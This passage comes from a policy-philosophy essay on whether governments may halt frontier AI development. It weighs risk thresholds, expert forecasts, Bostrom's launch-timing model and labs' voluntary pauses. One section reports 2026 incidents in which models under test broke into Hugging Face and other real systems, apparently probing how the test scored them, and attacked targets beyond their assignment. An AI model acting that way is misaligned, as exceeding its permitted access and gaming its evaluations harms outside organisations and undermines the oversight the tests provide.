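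Endörfer favors the ex post view and thinks compensation makes it less restrictive than critics suppose. He calls the ex ante view callous. If an Amish farmer loses his arm to a falling part, Endörfer argues, he deserves compensation for the arm, but the ex ante view can justify only a payment discounted for how unlikely the injury was.

Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. When one event would kill everybody, a 0.1% chance of the event leaves a 99.9% chance that it kills nobody, so the harm is not foreseeable in his sense and even an ex post contractualist may discount it. Ex post contractualism, which seemed to forbid air travel, therefore has no special objection to a small risk of extinction. Anyone who wants a contractualist argument for a halt should probably make it on the ex ante view, comparing the size of the risk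 to each person with what others would lose.

That comparison does not always favor a halt. An 80-year-old has about a one-in-20 chance of dying within the year, and might gladly accept an added one-in-1,000 risk of death for a real prospect of better medicine. A 10-year-old granddaughter has much less to gain and nearly her whole life to lose. A training run exposes both to the risk or neither, so a contractualist has to decide whether her objection to the run is stronger than her grandparent's objection to a halt. Hers seems stronger to me only if the medicine is uncertain or could come later without the risk.

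Contractualism also leaves out what many people find worst about extinction. It does not allow objections to be added together, so each person has the same objection to a model that might kill eight billion people as to one that might kill that person alone. People who never come to exist cannot easily object at all. Someone who cares about the number of deaths, or about future generations, needs a theory that allows adding up.

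### Consent

Most of these difficulties would disappear if everyone had agreed to the risk. Lab employees may have accepted it, but they cannot accept it on their neighbors' behalf.

Using a chatbot does not amount to consent either. A customer who accepts the terms of service may have agreed to put up with bad advice from that product, but not to the training of a later and more dangerous system. Consent normally requires a way to say no, and cancelling a subscription does not provide one, because it leaves the customer just as exposed to that system's risks.

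People might more plausibly consent to such a risk by living under a democratic government. John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government merely by traveling on its roads. David Hume replied that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying aboard a ship, even if he was carried on while asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. People have even less chance of leaving when the risk covers the whole planet.

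But a legislature can have authority without everyone's consent. It may approve an airport over the protests of people who live nearby, and they usually have to accept the decision, partly because they had a vote and can campaign to reverse it. If a legislature voted to permit a risk of extinction, at least the country's own citizens would have had a vote, but they could not reverse the decision after a catastrophe. Without any vote, a developer can claim only that no law forbids the work, which hardly shows that the public accepted the danger.

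Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, because one person could veto any AI model or power station. Developers have not consented to a halt either. Both sides therefore have to argue that people could reasonably accept their rule.

### Unchecked developers and unchecked regulators

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases all his life is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Pettit calls the absence of such power non-domination.

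Supporters of a halt can object that voluntary restraint leaves everyone else dependent on a lab's goodwill, since the lab alone decides whether to train a system that might kill people. A promise to be careful does not remove that dependence, because the lab can withdraw the promise. The objection would apply even to a lab that had behaved well so far.

Pettit's theory concerns people who can deliberately control what others do, and a lab that might cause an accident does not control anyone in that way. The theory applies better to a company whose system is powerful enough to let it give orders to everyone else. It also does not by itself show that a halt is the right remedy, since governments deal with the unchecked power of chemical plants mostly by inspecting them.

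The same theory also calls for limits on the regulator. An official who could stop any training run for any reason would dominate developers even if he never used that power, and the government's "supply-chain risk" label for Anthropic suggests how officials might use it. Pettit's answer is to give the citizens affected by the state's interference control over it. For a halt, this would mean published rules that apply to every developer, reasons for each order, and an appeal to someone other than the official who gave it. Such a law would still coerce developers, but not at one official's discretion.

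### Ten developers with a small risk each

Suppose ten developers each train a system in the same year, and each system has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The 0.1% figure is hypothetical and keeps the arithmetic easy. Nobody knows the real probability, and experts disagree enormously about it.

If the ten risks are independent, the chance that all ten systems turn out harmless is 0.999 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.990. The combined risk of extinction is therefore:

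1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00996, or about 1%

If each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive, each one's expected death toll is about 8 million. This is an average over many hypothetical cases, and in 999 out of 1,000 of them the developer kills nobody.

Safety regulators, such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), already publish limits for risks that industry imposes on the public. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, describe the usual scheme, which sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The boundaries come from HSE's 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

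| Case | Chance of death per person per year | Compared with HSE's limit for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 times lower |
| Limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | Equal |
| Limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times higher |
| One developer in the example | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times higher |
| All ten developers | About 1 in 100 | About 100 times higher |

A single developer would therefore expose everyone on Earth to the highest risk that HSE tolerates for workers, who chose their jobs and are paid for them. If the 0.1% were the risk over ten years instead of one, each developer would impose the highest risk HSE tolerates for the public, and the ten together would impose about ten times that limit.

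*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* reports HSE's view that a regulator must address wider societal concerns as well as the risk to each individual. One of HSE's criteria treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above one in 5,000 a year. Each developer's 0.1% risk would be five times that limit even if its accident killed only 50. Engineers often extend the criterion by lowering the permitted chance in proportion to the number of deaths. For 8.3 billion deaths, this gives a limit of about one in 830 billion a year, which no developer could ever show it had met. HSE wrote these limits for industrial plants, so they are better evidence that a 0.1% risk is too high than of what the limit for AI should be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to define acceptable risk for frontier AI among the questions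 that researchers and standards bodies still have to answer.

On HSE's figures, a government could justify stopping any of the ten developers. Stopping one would reduce expected deaths by about 8 million, even if the other nine continued and the total risk fell only from about 1% to 0.9%. A developer might object that this reduction is too small to justify stopping it, but all ten could make the same objection.

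The choice is harder when the risks are smaller. Suppose each of ten developers imposes a one-in-20,000 chance of extinction, which is half of HSE's limit for an individual member of the public. Each is within the limit, but their combined risk is about five times the limit. Nozick discussed the general problem and thought that people could have good reason to prohibit the whole collection of acts, but that banning every one would be needlessly strict, since some could go ahead safely. Here two developers could continue within the limit. Somebody would have to choose which two, perhaps by taxing the risk or by judging whose work was most valuable, and Nozick recognized that either method needs a central authority. The eight who had to stop could truthfully object that their work was no more dangerous than that of the two who continued.

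The calculation also changes if the risks are not independent. All ten developers might use the same training method, with the same hidden flaw. In the extreme case, either every system would be deadly or none would, and the combined risk would be 0.1% instead of 1%. Each developer could then correctly say that its own system added no danger as long as the others went ahead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the broader difficulty of tracking accumulated risk when some developers measure only the marginal risk of their own models. In this extreme case, a government that stopped nine of the ten developers would coerce them without making anyone safer.

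## How much evidence a democracy needs before it restricts

Limits like those of Britain's Health and Safety Executive help only a government that knows roughly how large a risk is. Engineers can estimate the risk from a chemical plant because others have failed before. Nobody has such a record for an AI catastrophe, and informed people give probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands. Nobody can yet prove that AI systems are dangerous or that they are safe, so whichever side has to prove its case will probably lose, whether that is the supporters of a halt or the developers.

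### Coercion on a contested belief

Many liberal philosophers accept a principle of public justification, which requires coercive laws to rest on reasons that reasonable citizens with different beliefs could accept. In the usual religious examples, a legislature may not ban pork just because a scripture forbids it, since citizens who reject the scripture have no reason to accept the ban. John Rawls applied a similar test to facts in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he held that citizens deciding basic political questions should rely on common sense and on the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial".

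Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this principle to AI in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". In their view, policymakers who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, especially when the policy burdens some people much more than others. They give the example of restricting open-weight models, which would require people who benefit from those models to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

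Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on campaigners, who use high estimates of risk to justify taking freedom away and so must show that the estimates are not too high. Both writers think estimates could also be too low, but they leave that question out, since hardly anyone proposes restricting freedom because the risk is small.

The principle is harder to apply to facts than to religion, because governments often have to act while scientists still disagree. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals they suspected of destroying the ozone layer, although scientists had not yet settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. Under a strict reading of Rawls's test, governments should have waited. But the treaty's supporters had measurements and a chemical mechanism that any critic could examine. Narayanan and Kapoor complain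 that forecasts of extinction from AI lack comparable support.

### Why nobody can check the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the risk of human extinction by AI amount to guesses, because forecasters have only their own judgment to rely on. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to human extinction by AI has ever happened. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the substitutes that forecasters have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, but there is no equivalent theory for AI.

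A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can estimate the probability of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor demonstrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. A second gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, so when the true probability is one in a million, she overstates it ten-thousandfold. Their forecasts differ only on rare events, and by at most one percentage point, so their scores are almost identical. To be confident of telling them apart, a judge would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

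They suspect the exaggeration is common. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Forecasters also have a good reason to round up from zero, because one popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens.

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds. In a larger survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts in 2023,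 the median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Some individuals give much lower or higher estimates. In 2025 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while the physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation at over 90%.

Experts also disagree about the timing. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2032.

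All this is a good reason for a legislator to distrust any particular number, but a worse reason to reject restrictions, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know that a restriction would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

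Another of the essay's readers argued, perhaps more usefully for a legislature, that lawmakers need to know how much a law would change the risk. An overall probability of doom doesn't measure that. One can ask what would happen if people did nothing about an asteroid, but if people did nothing about AI, nobody would build it and there would be no risk.

### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's narrower version

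The opposite approach, known as the precautionary principle, is to act before there is proof. Its mild form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, which almost anyone could accept. The strong form, from a 1998 conference of scientists and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin, shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to carry on the risky activity.

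The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids every option. Approving a drug exposes patients to its side effects and refusing it leaves them exposed to the disease, so the principle forbids both. Sunstein thinks people don't notice this because some dangers come to mind much more easily than others. A killer AI is easier to picture than an unknown patient who dies in 2035 of a disease that a better model would have cured in 2034.

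Sunstein still supported precaution in some cases. He proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for when the worst outcome would be catastrophic and regulators cannot say how likely it is. Regulators may then guard against that outcome, as long as they take account of the precaution's costs and whether it creates catastrophic dangers of its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no credible probability of extinction by AI exists, which is more or less the situation in which Sunstein would allow precaution. They would answer that this reasoning could justify precaution against any catastrophe people can imagine. They compare it to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough to make belief in God the rational choice. Sunstein's principle does require some evidence that the worst case is realistic. There is more such evidence for extinction by AI than for an alien landing,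 because companies are openly trying to build the systems in question, but people disagree about how much more.

A requirement to test models easily passes Sunstein's conditions because it is fairly cheap and endangers nobody. An indefinite prohibition passes much less clearly, if at all. It might prevent the discovery of a great many cures, and if it put one government in charge of all advanced AI, it could produce a different kind of catastrophe.

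### The October 2025 statement

The best-known proposal of that kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, also organized the 2023 open letter. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The only other text is a paragraph of context, which describes superintelligence as able to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

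The first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The number of signatories later passed 71,000.

The statement's restriction is formally a pause, since it ends when the conditions are met, but it places the whole burden of proof on developers and sets a very high standard. The 169 people in the 2022 tournament were paid to debate the danger for months and still did not agree, so a broad consensus that superintelligence is safe may take decades or never come. Narayanan and Kapoor cite such disagreement as a reason not to restrict AI, but under the statement it would keep the restriction in force.

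### Tegmark against Ball

Tegmark and Ball argued about the statement in Shapira's 2025 podcast *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark opened by noting that a company must satisfy independent experts that a medicine or an airplane is safe enough before selling it. He complained that America has "more regulations on sandwiches than superintelligence", and said that letting companies build superintelligence without such a check would amount to corporate welfare.

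Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, which is far too high. The usual estimate is around 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, where Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. The correct figures support Tegmark's argument better than his own did, because they show that her refusal prevented harm.

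Ball replied that drug licensing has drawbacks too. The FDA judges a drug by its average result in large groups, on the assumption that a disease is much the same in everyone. Scientists now think that many cancers differ from patient to patient and need individual treatments, but companies, officials and the people who run clinical trials depend on the old system. Ball argued that a license for AI would similarly write today's guesses about the technology into law. He did not want to abolish drug testing, but he said that every system of advance approval faces "a high burden of proof", and he did not think AI licensing had met it.

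They also disagreed about whether a law could define what it banned. Ball described a system that has solved the great open problems in mathematics, speeds up AI research and writes better code than any human. He expected one by about 2030 and did not think it would be especially dangerous, but most definitions of superintelligence would include it. Tegmark answered that the law could avoid defining superintelligence by listing outcomes that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and requiring the company to show that its system would not cause them.

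This deals with the problem of definition, but it abandons the ban that the statement calls for. A rule that lets a company proceed once it has shown that its product is safe is a licensing requirement, and Ball pointed out at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban. Tegmark said the statement was deliberately vague. In his view, the public first has to agree that it wants some restriction, and then experts can work out the wording, as he said happened with laws against child pornography.

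Ball also had two objections to the license. The first was that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to show that particular parts meet particular standards, not that a plane will never crash, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. The second was that he expected the list of forbidden outcomes to grow. He would not worry about the results if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would worry about a panel of interest groups that asked whether a model might eliminate jobs, because it might block a model that was good for nearly everyone. Tegmark agreed that this was a real danger and said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its system will not overthrow the government.

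The statement's conditions may be impossible to meet. Ball doubted that researchers could establish whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. If the law forbids building it, they can never gather the evidence needed to lift the prohibition. An exception for an approved group would give that group a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, and Ball's worst fear about AI was tyranny. Tegmark never fully answered this objection. The comparison with medicines does not help him, because a drug company makes the drug before it runs the trial, and the FDA controls who may take it. His comparison with dangerous research on viruses is closer, since governments restrict that work inside the laboratory, but they still permit some of it under strict containment.

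The public condition looks easier to meet. Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the institute's own poll, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. When Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, he was probably counting everyone outside the 5%, including people with no opinion.

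Ball and Tegmark's underlying disagreement was about whether society can safely learn from its mistakes. Ball, like Thierer, wanted courts to deal with harms as they arise and standards to develop from experience. Tegmark thought this had worked well for fire and cars and would still work for most AI. But he argued that technology eventually becomes so powerful that even one mistake would be unacceptable, which is why nobody is allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb and pay for the damage later. Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with disasters whose damage exceeds a company's assets, but he did not accept that extinction was likely, because nobody had given him a persuasive account of how it would happen.

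### What the 2026 incidents add

Ball also said he did not believe OpenAI, Anthropic or their rivals would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. But in 2026, models broke into Hugging Face and other real systems during testing, before they were released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published a report. The British government's AI Security Institute later reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, with some safeguards switched off, sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment in a simulation.

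Before 2026, a legislator who wanted to restrict testing inside a lab had to rely on forecasts that reasonable people could reject. Legislators can now point to the events in these reports, which the developers themselves disclosed and hardly anyone disputes. Those events would satisfy even Rawls's strict test as grounds for a law on how companies contain the models they are testing. They also show a weakness in Tegmark's analogy, because a license that applied only at the point of sale, as drug approval mostly does, would have come too late to prevent them.

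The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. In none of them did people permanently lose control of a model, and METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face case were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, which is worrying but far from trying to take over the world. Astronomers can use small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of large ones because they know how the two are related, but nobody knows how the frequency of unauthorized break-ins is related to the chance of a takeover. Ten more incidents like these would therefore not let anyone calculate that chance. They would show that containment keeps failing, and a government could reasonably respond by requiring any lab whose containment has failed to stop testing until it has fixed the fault.

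### A one-year pause in numbers

Assumed numbers can still show which disagreements matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, and that a one-year pause would cut the chance by a fifth, to 4%. With 8.2 billion people alive, the pause saves:

0.05 × 0.2 × 8.2 billion = 82 million expected lives

Now suppose that superintelligence, if it went well, would end all deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would mean about 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. The pause would still save 22 million more lives than were lost to the delay.

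Small changes in the inputs reverse this.

| Chance of catastrophe | Cut from a one-year pause | Deaths the technology would prevent each year | Expected lives saved by pausing | Lives lost by pausing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | One fifth | All (60 million) | 82 million | 60 million | Pause |
| 5% | One tenth | All | 41 million | 60 million | Proceed |
| 3% | One fifth | All | 49 million | 60 million | Proceed |
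| 20% | One twentieth | All | 82 million | 60 million | Pause |
| 0.38% | One fifth | All | 6 million | 60 million | Proceed |
| 0.38% | One fifth | One in 20 (3 million) | 6 million | 3 million | Pause |
| 0.01% | One fifth | One in 20 | 0.2 million | 3 million | Proceed |

If the technology would end all deaths, a pause is worth it only when it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.73 percentage points. If the pause cuts that chance by one fifth, it is worth it only when the chance starts above 3.7%. People with ordinary views can therefore disagree about a pause, since the median expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance at 3% and the median researcher in the 2023 survey put it at 5%.

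How much a pause would reduce the risk matters just as much, and there is even less evidence about it. If safety researchers make good progress during the pause, it might reduce the risk by a third. But if the pause only lets a less careful developer take the lead, it might raise the risk from 5% to 6%, adding 82 million expected deaths to the 60 million.

The case against pausing depends most on the assumption that the technology would end all deaths. If it instead gave another ten years of life to each of the 60 million people who die in a year, a year's delay would lose 600 million years of life. If people have about 40 years left on average, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 3.3 billion years, more than five times as much. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but rather little from a year's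 delay.

### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than most people to draw attention to the danger with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out a much fuller version of this calculation, and the results mostly favor a fairly early launch. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive today will die without it.

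He counts only the interests of people who already exist. On average they have about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, an immediate launch gives people more expected years than never launching whenever:

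(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

If the technology extends remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 33%. The first result therefore depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. The table gives his answers for research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row adds an assumption to the one above it.

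| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

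Slow progress is not always a reason to wait. If research achieves nothing, waiting adds no safety while people go on dying, so under the simplest model it is better to launch at once, even with a 95% risk.

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after a developer has built the system but before it deploys it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios the pause lasts from a few months to a few years. If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, he prefers to let the results determine the launch date, so that developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a society that gives them priority should launch earlier still.

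One of Bostrom's assumptions makes short pauses look too harmful by overstating how many people would die during them. To get an average of 40 remaining years, his simple model gives everyone a one-in-40 chance of dying each year. Among 8.2 billion people, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million. Real death rates are low for the young and climb steeply with age, which a constant rate cannot reproduce. For a pause of a year or two, today's actual death rate is the relevant one.

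The difference is large enough to reverse a result. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. If the 5% risk from the earlier example falls by a fifth every year, r is about 0.223. With Bostrom's death rate, the expression is then 0.51, so the best choice under the formula is to launch at once. With the actual death rate, it is 1.68, and the best choice is to wait about two years and four months.

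Other critics object to the paper's ethics. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, classes *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Some readers who commented on the paper online were troubled that it leaves out future generations. One argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another objected that a surgical patient decides for himself, whereas the paper calculates on everyone's behalf and ignores much of what people want, such as a future for their children or for the world not to end. A third defended Bostrom, citing falling birth rates and ordinary political debate as signs that most people care far more about the living than about distant descendants.

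Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view that only existing people matter and was studying one part of a more complicated ethics. He said the analysis could inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defense of the paper, but it limits the paper's use to legislators. A legislature that cares at all about people not yet born should wait longer than his tables indicate.

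Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. A halt might come too early and use up the public's patience, or push the work into military programs. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during it, so that AI leaps ahead when the halt ends. He thinks a government moratorium carries more of these dangers than a pause in which a leading company spends its head start on extra precautions. This is because the company's pause needs no enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. However, he estimates that the leading company is ahead by only a few months.

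## Whether voluntary restraint is enough

Bostrom gives practical reasons for preferring a company's own pause to a government moratorium, but there is also a liberal reason. A state should coerce people only when gentler means would fail, and letting companies restrain themselves is about as gentle as a policy can be. If voluntary restraint made AI development safe enough, a forced halt would be unjustified. AI companies have made, revised and sometimes dropped promises of restraint since 2023, so legislators can examine how those promises turned out.

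### Why two cautious companies would still race

Imagine two companies, A and B, that must each decide whether to slow down or speed up. The table uses invented numbers for the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B, counting profits, prestige and each company's own fear of a disaster.

| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A speeds up | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

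Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or speed up. If B slows down, A's payoff is 3 for slowing down and 5 for speeding up. If B speeds up, A's payoff is 0 for slowing down and 1 for speeding up. A therefore does better by speeding up whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both speed up and get 1, although both would prefer to slow down and get 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless.

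Repetition can change the result. Suppose the companies face the same choice every quarter, and each slows down on the understanding that if the other cheats, it will speed up for good. Let d be how much a company values next quarter's payoff compared with this quarter's, and let k be the number of quarters before the other side discovers the cheating. A cheat gets 5 for k quarters and 1 in every later quarter, while an honest company gets 3 throughout. Honesty pays as long as:

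dᵏ ≥ 1/2

If others discover cheating within one quarter, restraint is in a company's interest as long as it values the next quarter at least half as much as the present one. If discovery takes a year, the company has to value the next quarter at least 84% as much. Mutual inspection helps by shortening the time to discovery.

AI may also make d smaller, because the race might end. Suppose that in each quarter there is a one-in-three chance that somebody gets so far ahead, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, that nobody can catch up. Even a perfectly patient company then has a d of only about 0.67. Its agreement with a rival holds if cheating is detected within one quarter, but not if detection takes two.

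Reputation can encourage restraint even when companies face the choice only once. Suppose customers, recruits and investors punish a company for speeding up, and this reduces the value of speeding up by 3, to 2 if the rival slows down and minus 2 if the rival doesn't. Slowing down is now the better choice in both cases.

The table may also overstate how much the companies value racing ahead alone. A chief executive who thinks reckless development could kill everyone, including the company's own staff, might value it at only 2. Slowing down is then the best response to a rival that slows down, and A should do it whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. The remaining problem is trust, which inspection can largely solve, but trust is harder to establish among more companies. If A has seven rivals, each 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all seven do is only about 48%.

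Executives' statements in 2026 fit this more hopeful version fairly well. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained in November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A company that simply wanted to win would have less reason to care about this, though it might still say the same thing.

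### Asilomar and the 2023 open letter

Biologists provide the best-known case of successful restraint. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The "Asilomar moratorium" had lasted about seven months.

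The scientists who joined the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments had advantages that AI companies lack. The paused experiments were a small part of biology, and the scientists knew roughly when they would meet to decide what came next. Few laboratories could do the work, and their members published their results, so anyone who broke the moratorium could hardly have claimed credit without revealing it. There was also almost no money in the technique yet. Genentech, the first big company built on it, was founded in 1976.

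Most of the American scientists also depended on public grants, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar precautions a condition of its funding. The moratorium had been voluntary, but scientists who broke the rules that replaced it could lose their funding. Even so, in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the institutes had not yet certified as safe.

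EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) contrasts AI with science, arguing that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, "but commercial rivals rarely hold back". Its example is Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the open letter of March 2023, made an appeal similar to Berg's, but to an industry that was already commercial. It called for a public, verifiable and universal six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Supporters of a forced halt can therefore fairly say that they are asking for what the letter proposed if voluntary restraint failed.

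No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk signed the letter and then announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so for a while his company was doing roughly what the letter asked, though for its own reasons. An outsider could not have told restraint from an ordinary gap between products, which is why the organizers had wanted the pause to be verifiable.

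In July 2023, the labs made commitments to the White House on testing, security and sharing information, none of which required anyone to slow down. OpenAI reported that autumn that it had met one of the commitments by founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also pointed to its Superalignment team, which was studying how to keep superintelligent systems in line with human intentions, but it dissolved that team in May 2024.

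### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels and matched each level with precautions. The company promised to pause development if it could not put the precautions for the next level in place before a model reached it. Other leading companies then published their own safety frameworks.

Anthropic's safety policy started to loosen well before anyone had to pause. The company had promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that the current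 policy did specify which capabilities would trigger ASL-4. But the current policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the original had promised. The change was modest, and Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing it, but the company itself decided whether its own promise was out of date.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer. This is the same reasoning as in the race game. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member said the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves]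 to the mast".

A promise to pause becomes useful only when stopping is expensive, because that is when a company will want to change its mind. Anthropic's argument against keeping the promise if other companies don't pause may well be correct, but it implies that voluntary restraint by a single company doesn't work.

Anthropic's current policy does require it in some circumstances to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has used up its lead, according to *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a scenario posted on the forum LessWrong. In the scenario, Anthropic has a two-month lead and loses perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day while it waits. A company under that rule would stop for longest when it was far ahead, and hardly at all when rivals were close behind and most likely to be cutting corners.

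### What the labs actually stopped in 2026

After their models broke into other organizations' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some work, and no law made them.

| Company and month | What it stopped | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
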